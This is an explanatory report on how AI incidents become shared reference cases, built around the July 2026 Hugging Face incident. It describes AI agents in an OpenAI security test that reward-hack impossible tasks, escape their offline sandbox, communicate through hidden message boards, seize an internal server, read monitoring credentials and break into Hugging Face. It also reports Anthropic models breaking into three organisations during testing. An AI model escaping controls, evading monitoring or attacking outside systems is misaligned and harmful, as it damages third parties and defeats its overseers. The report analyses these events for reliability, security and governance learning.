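# How AI incidents become shared reference cases for reliability, security and governance teams

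## What is a reference case, and how can one recognise it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operators had not authorised. Most incidents attract little notice outside the organisations that dealt with them. A few become reference cases, which means that people outside those organisations cite them by name to explain something, justify a decision or make a comparison with another event. Teachers of business ethics have long used the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a vulnerable fuel tank, in this way. The most prominent recent reference case is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents.

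### Incidents, near misses and postmortems

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. For their own work they chose a broad definition that includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The definitions in *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), are stricter: they require actual harm for an incident and classify events that could plausibly lead to harm separately as "hazards".

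Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on the definition used. In July 2026 a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and nobody forwarded it. Under the OECD's wording this is probably a hazard, but it is an incident under any definition that counts unauthorised action as well as harm.

After a serious incident, somebody usually writes a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what the organisation plans to fix. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on reliability engineering, says a postmortem should cover the impact, the steps staff took to limit it, the root causes and the follow-up work. Google wants postmortems to be blameless because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. The writer therefore looks for causes and assumes that everyone acted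 in good faith on the information they had.

Several kinds of team may read the same postmortem. Reliability teams keep systems running and respond to outages. Security teams prevent, detect and contain unauthorised access. After a break-in, they sort through logs and reconstruct timelines, which OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* calls "unglamorous work". Alignment teams research whether models pursue what their developers intend. Governance teams handle policy, legal duties, risk approval and disclosure.

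### Cases and categories

Google's engineers write a postmortem after "data loss of any kind". Google set this category before any particular loss occurred, and it covers every data loss, however unremarkable. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also uses categories. Its record of the Hugging Face break-in, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), lists two types of harm (economic or property, and reputational), two industries and one affected group, business. A break-in at another hosting company could carry exactly the same labels, which makes them useful for counting incidents.

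A reference case combines a story, a cause and a moral. Someone who brings up the Hugging Face incident in a meeting usually means that agents under test got out and attacked another company, that something specific allowed it, and that their colleagues should therefore do something. The story is fairly fixed, but the cause and the moral depend a good deal on who is talking. Two ideas from sociology help explain this.

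### The boundary object

A boundary object is something several groups use together although each understands it differently. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, developed the idea from the early records of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it. She wanted to record California's wildlife before it vanished. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted decades of precise data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors cared about conservation and enjoyed the expeditions, trappers wanted money for skins, and the university administration judged the museum by its funding and prestige.

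These people never agreed on what the museum was for, but it still worked. Star and Griesemer argue that cooperation in general does not need consensus. They explain this partly by standard methods and partly by shared objects. Grinnell had collectors record habitat and time of capture in a fixed format, which they could do without knowing any evolutionary theory. Shared objects have to be "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and also "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". California was one such object. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but showed shaded "life zones", an ecological concept that the collectors had no use for.

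Star and Griesemer call such maps "coincident boundaries" and list three other kinds of object: repositories such as libraries, ideal types such as the concept of a species, and standardised forms. A named incident seems closest to the maps. Everybody shares the outline (which companies, which month, roughly what happened), and each profession adds its own details, such as network logs for the engineer and duties to notify for the lawyer.

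Two decades later, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that most people who borrowed the concept of a boundary object had kept only the part about differing interpretations. The original concept also included the working arrangements that the object serves and the movement back and forth between a loose shared version and the tailored local ones. By that standard, an incident that security staff and lawyers interpret differently becomes a boundary object only if they also work with it together, for example in a review where both depend on one timeline. A case that each profession cites only in its own newsletters may not qualify.

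### The landmark narrative

A landmark narrative is one story that comes to stand for a whole class of problem. *Social Problems as Landmark Narratives* (Nichols, 1997) studies the case of the First National Bank of Boston, which pleaded guilty in February 1985 to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers to foreign banks and paid a $500,000 fine. The offence was missing paperwork, and "money laundering" was not yet a crime. The press made the case a scandal by linking the unfiled forms to laundering, and then by reporting that members of a reputed crime family had bought nearly $2 million in cashier's checks from the bank with cash they brought in paper bags.

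Nichols counted the stories about banks and money laundering in three national newspapers during 1985 and 1986. Bank of Boston got 38, and no other bank got more than seven. Crocker National Bank got only four, although it had failed to report $3.9 billion and its failures involved 29 branches, compared with two at Bank of Boston. Bank of America paid a record penalty of $4.75 million and got three. Bank of Boston was not the first offender either. In 1977, Chemical Bank had pleaded guilty to more than 200 misdemeanours under the same law, in a case that also involved paper bags.

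Nichols suggests that Boston stood out because prosecutors needed an example, the bank's great respectability made for a better scandal, and the revelations came out one at a time, which suited newspapers. He concedes that a definitive explanation is impossible, because it would require knowing how editors and officials saw every case they passed over.

The effects on other banks are easier to trace. By late 1985, more than sixty financial institutions had admitted violations. A congressman pointed out that one of them, Shawmut Bank, had begun its internal review on the day of the Boston fine. Banks filed about 68,000 cash reports a month in 1985 and more than 270,000 a month a year later. Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986.

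However, a presidential commission had already recommended such a law in 1984, before anyone outside the investigation had reason to think about Bank of Boston. The case gave force to an existing proposal. Genova, in *The "Appearance of Corruption" and "Pinstriped Crooks"*, finds the same pattern after the energy company Enron collapsed. Two American laws of 2002, on campaign finance and corporate accountability, were presented as responses to Enron but grew out of older reform efforts.

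### What the two ideas predict

If an incident that several professions use works as a boundary object, its basic outline should stay the same while interpretations of it multiply, and teams should be able to act on it together while still disagreeing about the cause. If it works as a landmark narrative, one interpretation should gradually displace the others. The attention it gets should then have little to do with its severity, and people should forget earlier, worse events and keep citing the case to argue for rules they already wanted.

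One incident could be both a boundary object and a landmark, with newspapers and legislators agreeing on a single moral while engineers and lawyers draw their own. Either description could also turn out to be wrong. An incident is not a boundary object if professions cannot agree even on its outline, and it is not a landmark in Nichols's sense if the attention it gets is proportional to the damage it did. Each idea rests here on close study of a single institution, a museum for boundary objects and a bank for landmarks, so it seems best to treat both as hypotheses when the subject is AI.

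### Three signs

Neither idea provides a way to tell a reference case from an event that is merely famous, so this report uses its own working definition, which has no standing in the literature. An AI incident is a reference case when people use its name without explaining it, at least two professions cite it, and organisations that had no part in it act because of it.

Unexplained use is the easiest sign to look for. The best evidence is a passing mention in a text about something else, where the writer assumes the reader knows the story. A headline is weaker evidence, because the article below it can explain the name. By 27 August, a security magazine had used the name without explanation in a headline, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026). An Associated Press report of 10 October, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), used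 the phrase "what is now referred to as the Hugging Face incident". This wording is good evidence that the name was established, although the same sentence also explained what had happened.

The law firm Lowenstein went further in its alert *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, warning of the questions that will follow "an incident like Hugging Face and Modal" (Modal is a cloud-computing company) and using the two company names in place of any description. But readers of an alert about a disclosure can be expected to have followed the news. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a research paper from September 2026, still includes a paragraph of explanation.

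To show that an incident is cited across professions, one needs material that members of a profession produce for their colleagues or clients, and that uses the incident to support a point about their own work. General news coverage is weak evidence because everybody reads it. The Hugging Face incident easily meets this test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its own *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July. Three days later UVA Darden, a business school, drew a lesson for managers about prompt disclosure in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated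 and Behaved* (2026). Haldar argues from an engineer's point of view, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, that the incident was a systems problem more than an alignment problem.

Action by outsiders matters most and is the hardest to establish. The minimum evidence is a dated change at an organisation that had no part in the incident, together with that organisation's own statement that the incident was the reason, so repairs at OpenAI or Hugging Face do not count. Timing alone is weak evidence, because other AI companies disclosed misbehaviour by their own models in the months after July 2026 and some of those disclosures might have come anyway. A stated reason can also mislead, as the laws that followed Bank of Boston and Enron suggest. The fourfold rise in banks' cash reports is stronger evidence because it shows that banks changed what they did as well as what they said. *AI Agent Swarms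 as Researchers* is a modest but clear example for the Hugging Face incident, which it names as one of two events that led to its experiment. The experiment examined what the same kind of agents would do if people deliberately directed them at a problem worth solving.

An incident can show one sign of a reference case and lack the others. For example, Google's reliability engineers re-enact old postmortems with new colleagues in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. They may learn a great deal from an outage they replay for years, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it.

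### The limits of the evidence

Companies keep most of their internal reviews confidential, so most of the evidence one would want is unavailable. Google urges its engineers to share postmortems with the widest audience that could benefit, but the channels it describes are internal: the engineering team, a mailing list and a repository of past incidents. One has to rely instead on published postmortems, official guidance, laws and press reports.

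These substitutes also have faults. Companies choose which postmortems to publish and what to leave out. Public incident databases do not make up for these omissions, because Wei and Heim judge that they often lack the information needed to learn about safety. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two of them for incidents that affected workers and found that they rely heavily on news reports, and therefore on how journalists framed each event. A case that the press has made famous will therefore look important in the databases too, so press coverage and database entries are not independent evidence of its importance.

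The third sign is the hardest to observe from outside. If a security team spent August 2026 checking its own test environments because of the Hugging Face incident and found nothing wrong, an outsider would have no way of knowing. But a company that mentions the incident in a press release leaves a public trace even if it changed nothing. Public citations are therefore only moderate evidence that a case had influence, and their absence is poor evidence that it had none.

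## What happened in the Hugging Face incident, and how did it get its name?

The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers each published a long account, and all three agree on the outline of what happened.

### From the test to the disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the research model carried out most of the activity.

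Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and Redwood, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on such tasks. Such cheating is a case of reward hacking, in which a model tries to score well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but starting on 8 July they got past the controls meant to ensure this, reached the internet and exchanged messages with one another.

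From 11 to 13 July, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, gaining administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and downloading four private code repositories. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Accounts differ on what they wanted. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that they were after the test's solutions, and maintained this in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Both August reports came out on the 26th, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

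Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents ran on or who had launched them, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the intrusion. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline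 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned what its agents had done by asking their victim for help. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

It stopped the ExploitGym runs and, by 25 July, all training and use of the research model. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. On security, it later concluded that no single control is reliable, that companies need several independent ones, and that attackers will soon use groups of agents on purpose. On alignment, it concluded that persistence, which it values in a model, can make misbehaviour worse, and that communication between agents can create risks of its own.

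OpenAI conceded that some signals, dating back to May, could have prompted an earlier response. It also stressed that the agents had run without the protections in its products. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not check such claims, which were outside the scope of their work.

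### The scale of the incident

The figures quoted for the incident's size come from two sets of records, one from each side of the break-in. Hugging Face counted the intruder's actions, reporting more than 17,000 recorded events in its notice of 16 July and about 17,600 reconstructed actions in its technical timeline of 27 July. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of these actions on 11 July.

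The total covers the whole campaign. The breakdown attributes the 3,779 actions on 9 July to the escape from OpenAI's test environment and to preparations. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that only some of the agents' activity ended up inside Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face's first notice also used a looser phrase, "tens of thousands of automated actions", which others repeated more widely than the count justifies. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated it on 20 July. It also appears in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, which summarises a panel held the day after Hugging Face released the lower figure.

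Wijk and colleagues studied the incident from OpenAI's side, using the messages the agents had sent and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so the participants were a small minority. The 70,000 figure does not mean that Hugging Face undercounted the agents' actions, because it counts messages and files.

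These numbers are estimates too. The transcripts were so long that the three researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

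### How the name settled

The incident was named after its victim before anybody knew who was responsible. On 19 July, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a note for security staff titled *Hugging Face's Autonomous AI Agent Breach* (2026). Axios also put Hugging Face in its headline the next day. For five days, Hugging Face was the only organisation that anyone could publicly connect with the attack, so both had little choice but to use its name.

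More names for the incident appeared after OpenAI's disclosure identified a second company as involved. On 22 July, Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face", and he used the same wording in later posts on his blog. Those posts are also tagged "openai-hugging-face-incident", but bloggers can add tags after publication, so the tag does not show when the phrase was first used. IANS, a research firm for security managers, held a briefing on 23 July titled *OpenAI Cyber Models Escape Sandbox, Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Such a descriptive title suggests that no shorter name was in common use yet.

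The same day, the Cloud Security Alliance gathered nearly 700 heads of corporate security. Its postmortem, published on 27 July with "Hugging Face Incident" in the title, drew on that meeting and on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team. More than fifty security leaders contributed. In a press release the next day, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) quoted its chief executive using the phrase "the Hugging Face incident" without explaining it. Readers could find the explanation in the release itself, but the quote is still an early example of the name that lasted.

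On 28 July the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, held a public panel on what it called the "OpenAI / Hugging Face breach". The panellists disagreed about how much the incident changed. In August WaterISAC (2026), which shares security information among American water utilities, recommended the recording to its members. SANS staff had also helped to write the Cloud Security Alliance's postmortem, and two of its authors sat on the panel. One of them, Lee, advised readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. The three organisations therefore did not take up the case independently. WaterISAC's notice shows that the case had become known beyond technology companies, but it is weak evidence that WaterISAC made its own judgement that the case mattered.

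People working on policy took up the case at almost the same time. Branch's essay *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (30 July 2026) and Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress*, published a day later, both named the two companies. A letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Rep. Casar in August asks whether OpenAI monitored the agent "during the Hugging Face incident". The sentence already mentions OpenAI, which may be why the name was shortened, since writers who had introduced both companies could use the shorter form without confusing anyone. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* had already used it this way in late July, when it reported the hopes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

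On 5 August, at Black Hat, a large security conference, OpenAI staff gave their first public talk on how the agents had broken into Hugging Face (Forlini, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that the speakers called the episode a "watershed moment". The session's official title included "The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident", according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026). Willison shortened this to "the Hugging Face Incident" when he wrote about it two days later. Journalists still mixed their terms. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) uses "hack" in the headline and "the Hugging Face incident" in the text.

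On 26 August OpenAI used both forms of the name. Its technical report has both companies in the title. The title of the accompanying post for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, omits OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. The outside researchers preferred "the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident" in their report. Cotra's separate piece in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, uses the stronger word "attack" and calls the event a major warning shot.

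The short form then spread to people with no stake in the matter. In September, Senator Josh Hawley wrote of "the Hugging Face incident" in a letter to OpenAI quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By 10 October, the Associated Press was using it as the accepted name in a timeline carried by ABC News. Two weeks later, Higgins (2026), a critic of the early coverage, referred to the incident by the company's name alone in his headline, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*.

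People probably settled on "incident" because nobody had a reason to object to it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both used "security incident" in the titles of their first announcements. "Attack" and "hack" imply intent, and people were already arguing about whether the agents had gone "rogue". The name is imprecise, because Hugging Face was involved in another security incident early in 2026, when hackers used its platform to spread malware to Android phones.

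### Why this incident and not another

Nobody appears to have studied why this case spread. Any explanation is an inference from a handful of incidents that companies and researchers disclosed within three months of one another, and those incidents differ in several ways at once.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. It had searched its records because of what happened at Hugging Face. In both cases, a leading AI company's models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests that should have been offline. Anthropic's models entered the live systems of more organisations than OpenAI's did.

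The Anthropic incident never acquired a comparable name. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) described what had happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identified the event by its date in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, and Willison referred to "Anthropic's own embarrassing cyber incident". A month later, Anthropic still referred to "three incidents" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

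#### The claim to be first

Almost everyone who wrote about the Hugging Face incident called it a first, though they meant different things. On 20 July Axios tentatively described it as one of the earliest recorded cyberattacks led by an AI agent. Hugging Face's chief executive, in a statement that OpenAI published, called it "possibly the first of its kind". The Cloud Security Alliance called it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. By late August OpenAI claimed only that it was the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

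Most of these claims are about what the public knew, so they would still be true if an earlier attack were discovered. Anthropic found its three incidents in old records, so some of them may have happened before July. Still, becoming public first seems to have mattered. Fortune (2026) introduced Anthropic's news with "If that sounds familiar" and then retold OpenAI's story. When people explain a second case by comparing it with the first, they make the first better known.

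But a case doesn't have to be the first of its kind to become a landmark. Bank of Boston became the landmark for money laundering eight years after Chemical Bank pleaded guilty. Being first also doesn't explain the name, since a first case could just as well have become "the OpenAI breakout".

#### Two well-known companies

OpenAI's fame must have helped the story into the newspapers, but Anthropic is also among the best-known AI companies, so the difference between the two cases may be the prominence of the victims rather than the developers. Hugging Face is far smaller than OpenAI, with about 250 employees in 2025, but people who build AI use its platform. Many security and engineering staff would have had to ask whether their own data was affected, as OpenAI did on 17 July. Hugging Face is also named after an emoji, which makes the name hard to forget.

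#### A victim that spoke for itself

Anthropic did not name the three organisations in its disclosure, so nobody could name the case after a victim or read a victim's account of it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had published an account before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

By OpenAI's count, the agents in the Hugging Face incident also used accounts on four other services. In its technical report, OpenAI identifies one service only as "Organization 1", and that part of the incident has no name of its own. The involvement of Modal, a cloud-computing company, became public because the agents had exploited an application that one of its customers ran there. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the company's own platform was not compromised. One law firm briefly used both Modal and Hugging Face in its name for the incident, but the names that lasted don't include Modal.

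A named victim is not enough to give an incident a settled name, though. The Associated Press timeline lists a false tip to a Philadelphia police website and failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada. Both victims are well-identified public bodies, but neither event has a settled name. As far as anyone has established, no agent got into either victim's systems, so the victims had little to reconstruct and publish.

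#### Detail

The published accounts were unusually detailed. Hugging Face's technical timeline ran to 23 pages, and the outside researchers' report to 91. Some of the details are vivid enough to retell, such as an agent's reaction when it found that it could reach other agents: "OH MY GOD!"

Most of this material came too late to explain the name. When the Cloud Security Alliance put "Hugging Face Incident" on its cover on 27 July, Hugging Face was only just releasing its timeline, the Black Hat talk was nine days away and the outside report was a month away. The level of detail better explains why the case stayed in use. A security chief or an alignment researcher could find something specific to cite in the documents, which is harder with a case known mainly from a single announcement by the company responsible.

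#### Disclosure in instalments

The public learned about the incident in stages, through the announcements of 16 and 21 July, then Hugging Face's timeline, two updates from OpenAI on 28 and 29 July, the Black Hat talk and the reports of 26 August. Some of these accounts made news for what they left out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's candour with OpenAI's brevity. The same day, reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether there might be more hacked systems, and he replied, "There could be, yeah."

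Platformer returned to the story after the last instalment, the outside researchers' report, because interest had "roared back to life" over the following weekend. Nichols made a similar point about Bank of Boston, where the revelations also came out one at a time.

A story that comes out in instalments may also be more likely to get a name than one that is over in a day, since each new article has to refer back to the earlier ones and a short label is quicker than a description. However, Anthropic also published a follow-up, on 31 August, and no name took hold for its case. By then the press could describe it as another case like Hugging Face.

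Politicians and advisers did much the same. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) cites "the recent OpenAI and Anthropic incidents" and then goes straight to the Hugging Face story. A 10 August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) requesting congressional hearings mentions both companies and then describes OpenAI's case in detail. Gartner promised that *Defending Against Rogue AI* (2026), its seminar for security managers, would also review Anthropic's incidents, but the seminar's title names only OpenAI and Hugging Face.

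#### Severity

The simplest explanation is that the Hugging Face incident was worse. It involved about 700 agents, while Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected test runs across Anthropic's three incidents combined. OpenAI said in its 28 July update that it had so far found nothing else of comparable severity or scale in its review. If severity explains the difference, the case does not fit Nichols's pattern, in which Bank of Boston got several times the coverage of banks with larger violations.

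Severity cannot be the whole explanation either, because the name was in formal use a month before the outside researchers published their finding that hundreds of agents had taken part. By 27 July, people knew that an AI system had broken into a company they had heard of, that the company had described the break-in publicly, and that OpenAI had admitted responsibility. Those facts seem enough to explain the name. The later revelations about scale and the steady release of new documents probably did more to keep the name in use than to establish it. To judge how much the named victim mattered, one would need a comparison with an equally serious break-in whose victim stayed anonymous, and none had become public by October.

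## What do different teams take from the same incident?

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the earliest was in late May, when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one using an improvised message board, where agents left one another notes. The board was on an internal server that supplied software packages to research runs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the server knocked it offline.

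Staff who investigated the next day found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The staff took it down, closed the routes they knew about and built a replacement, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. OpenAI says that the old board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they dealt with the outage.

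So staff had noticed at least twice that the agents were communicating, but the people making decisions in July did not know this. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. One possible reason is that an alert about attack-like behaviour looked like the test working as planned, since ExploitGym asks models to attack software. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account for most of this, because the remit of Wijk and colleagues excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation.

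The outage is a good case for comparing professions because reliability, security, alignment and governance teams could each have claimed it as their own problem.

### Lost availability

A reliability team would see the 4 July incident as an outage. A service that other people needed stopped working because of saturation, meaning it received more requests than it could handle. In *Life comes at you fast*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein doubts that AI will make services more reliable, partly because he thinks language models are more likely to cause saturation than to prevent it. He was writing about the code-hosting site GitHub, but his description also fits OpenAI's package server well.

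Reliability teams judge an outage largely by how long it lasts. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, criticised the hosting company Heroku for taking 8 hours to acknowledge an outage in 2025, 11 to isolate the problem and 23 to resolve it. OpenAI did reasonably well by this measure. The replacement server was running in little more than a day, and customers noticed nothing.

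The obvious fixes are to cap the number of requests a run can make, add capacity, and alert somebody before the server reaches its limit. These might have prevented the outage, but they would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and could have made it harder to foresee. Responders found the compromised server because it had crashed, and without the crash, the agents might have stayed in control of it.

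Reliability engineers also worry about losing the tools they need for a repair. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), about an earlier, unrelated OpenAI outage, notes that a failure sometimes breaks the operators' tools along with the service, so the operators have to improvise. OpenAI's agents came close to causing this problem deliberately. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A reliability team would want to keep the switch that stops a run where the agents cannot reach it.

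### A compromised system

For a security team, the important discovery of 5 July was that an intruder had administrator access. The team needs to know how the intruder got in, how far it went, and whether it is gone. OpenAI mostly followed standard practice: it revoked the credentials, preserved the server's storage as evidence, blocked the known flaw and told the vendor about it. These steps are designed for an outside intruder, but the intruders here were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI removed them on 5 July and launched more agents on the same kind of test two days later.

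Most of the published security advice is for companies that might be attacked the way Hugging Face was. The Cloud Security Alliance gave heads of security a schedule. Within a week, they should list their riskiest AI agents, block those agents' outgoing connections by default and give them an independent emergency shutdown. Within a month, they should check that they have an AI model that can analyse malicious code during a live attack. Within a quarter, they should rehearse several scenarios, including one in which their own agent attacks another company.

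The advice about a model for analysing code comes from an episode that other professions' accounts barely mention. When Hugging Face's responders gave the attack data to leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. Lee writes that this moment, "more than the break-in itself", is why the Cloud Security Alliance's postmortem deserves attention. He also recommends preparing for misleading evidence and planting fake credentials and systems, which agents struggle to tell from real ones. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because stray code from the test looked like real malware.

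Speakers on the SANS Institute panel thought the techniques were ordinary. Joshua Wright, who teaches there, saw nothing new in the attack chain and judged the agents well below the best human attackers, although he said it was hard to argue with the result. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance saw one new behaviour, swarming, in which many agents attack everything at once. He expected criminals or states to direct such models deliberately soon, and told companies to use the time before then to protect their one to three most important systems.

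For defenders like these, the event matters mainly as an early example of future attacks. Hugging Face said it published its timeline "because the technique matters more than the incident" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

This reading changed somewhat after OpenAI disclosed the warnings from May and June. Two days later, Dempsey (2026), in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, advised security teams to plan for agents that "pursue legitimate objectives in unintended ways" with no malicious intent. An alignment researcher would describe the problem in similar terms.

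### A score pursued by unintended means

An alignment team would ask what goal led the agents to take over a package server. Nobody had asked them to, and it was of little use to them except as a way to get a better score. The team would naturally keep the run stopped, read the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), and search the training records for rewards that could have taught this behavior.

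After 20 July, OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the model increasingly probed systems unrelated to its task, and was sometimes rewarded for it. The model had also trained while the original message board was in use. If training taught the model to look for routes, closing particular routes on 5 July could not have been enough. The agents' quick return on 8 July fits this explanation but only weakly supports it, since any capable attacker with an unfinished job might have tried again.

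OpenAI reported in its post of 26 August that in many cases the agents had found the correct answer days earlier but kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. A security team can ignore this detail because the damage is the same either way, but it matters a great deal to an alignment team because it means guarding the answers better would not have stopped these agents. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

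Two chapters of OpenAI's technical report present the incident quite differently. In "Lessons for Security", OpenAI warns organisations in general not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It advises them to have their own agents test their defences continuously, because it expects deliberate attacks of this kind soon. "Lessons for Alignment" is about OpenAI's own training and describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

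Both statements can be true, since people could deliberately reproduce what once happened by accident. But calling the incident an "outlier" seems too reassuring. OpenAI concedes in the same chapter that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task is solvable, and it deliberately trains for persistence. Two of the three contributing factors are therefore normal, and the third, communication between agents, had been present since May.

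### A duty to tell somebody

A governance team would ask who needed to know and who had the authority to decide. On 27 June the on-call staff let a run continue. In early July, leaders let the tests restart without knowing what their colleagues had seen. The remedy is a rule about which events staff must escalate and to whom, and who may stop or restart a run.

OpenAI is now writing such rules. It says that behaviour like this does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and it plans to define what triggers escalation, which teams must take part and who can make decisions. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that one of its most severe alerts is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have needed a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI also estimates,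 in retrospect, that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

#### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that even the break-in at Hugging Face may fall outside this definition, in which case these laws would not have required OpenAI to report it.

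Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars in damage, and Arnold and Llerena rule these out. The remaining category covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

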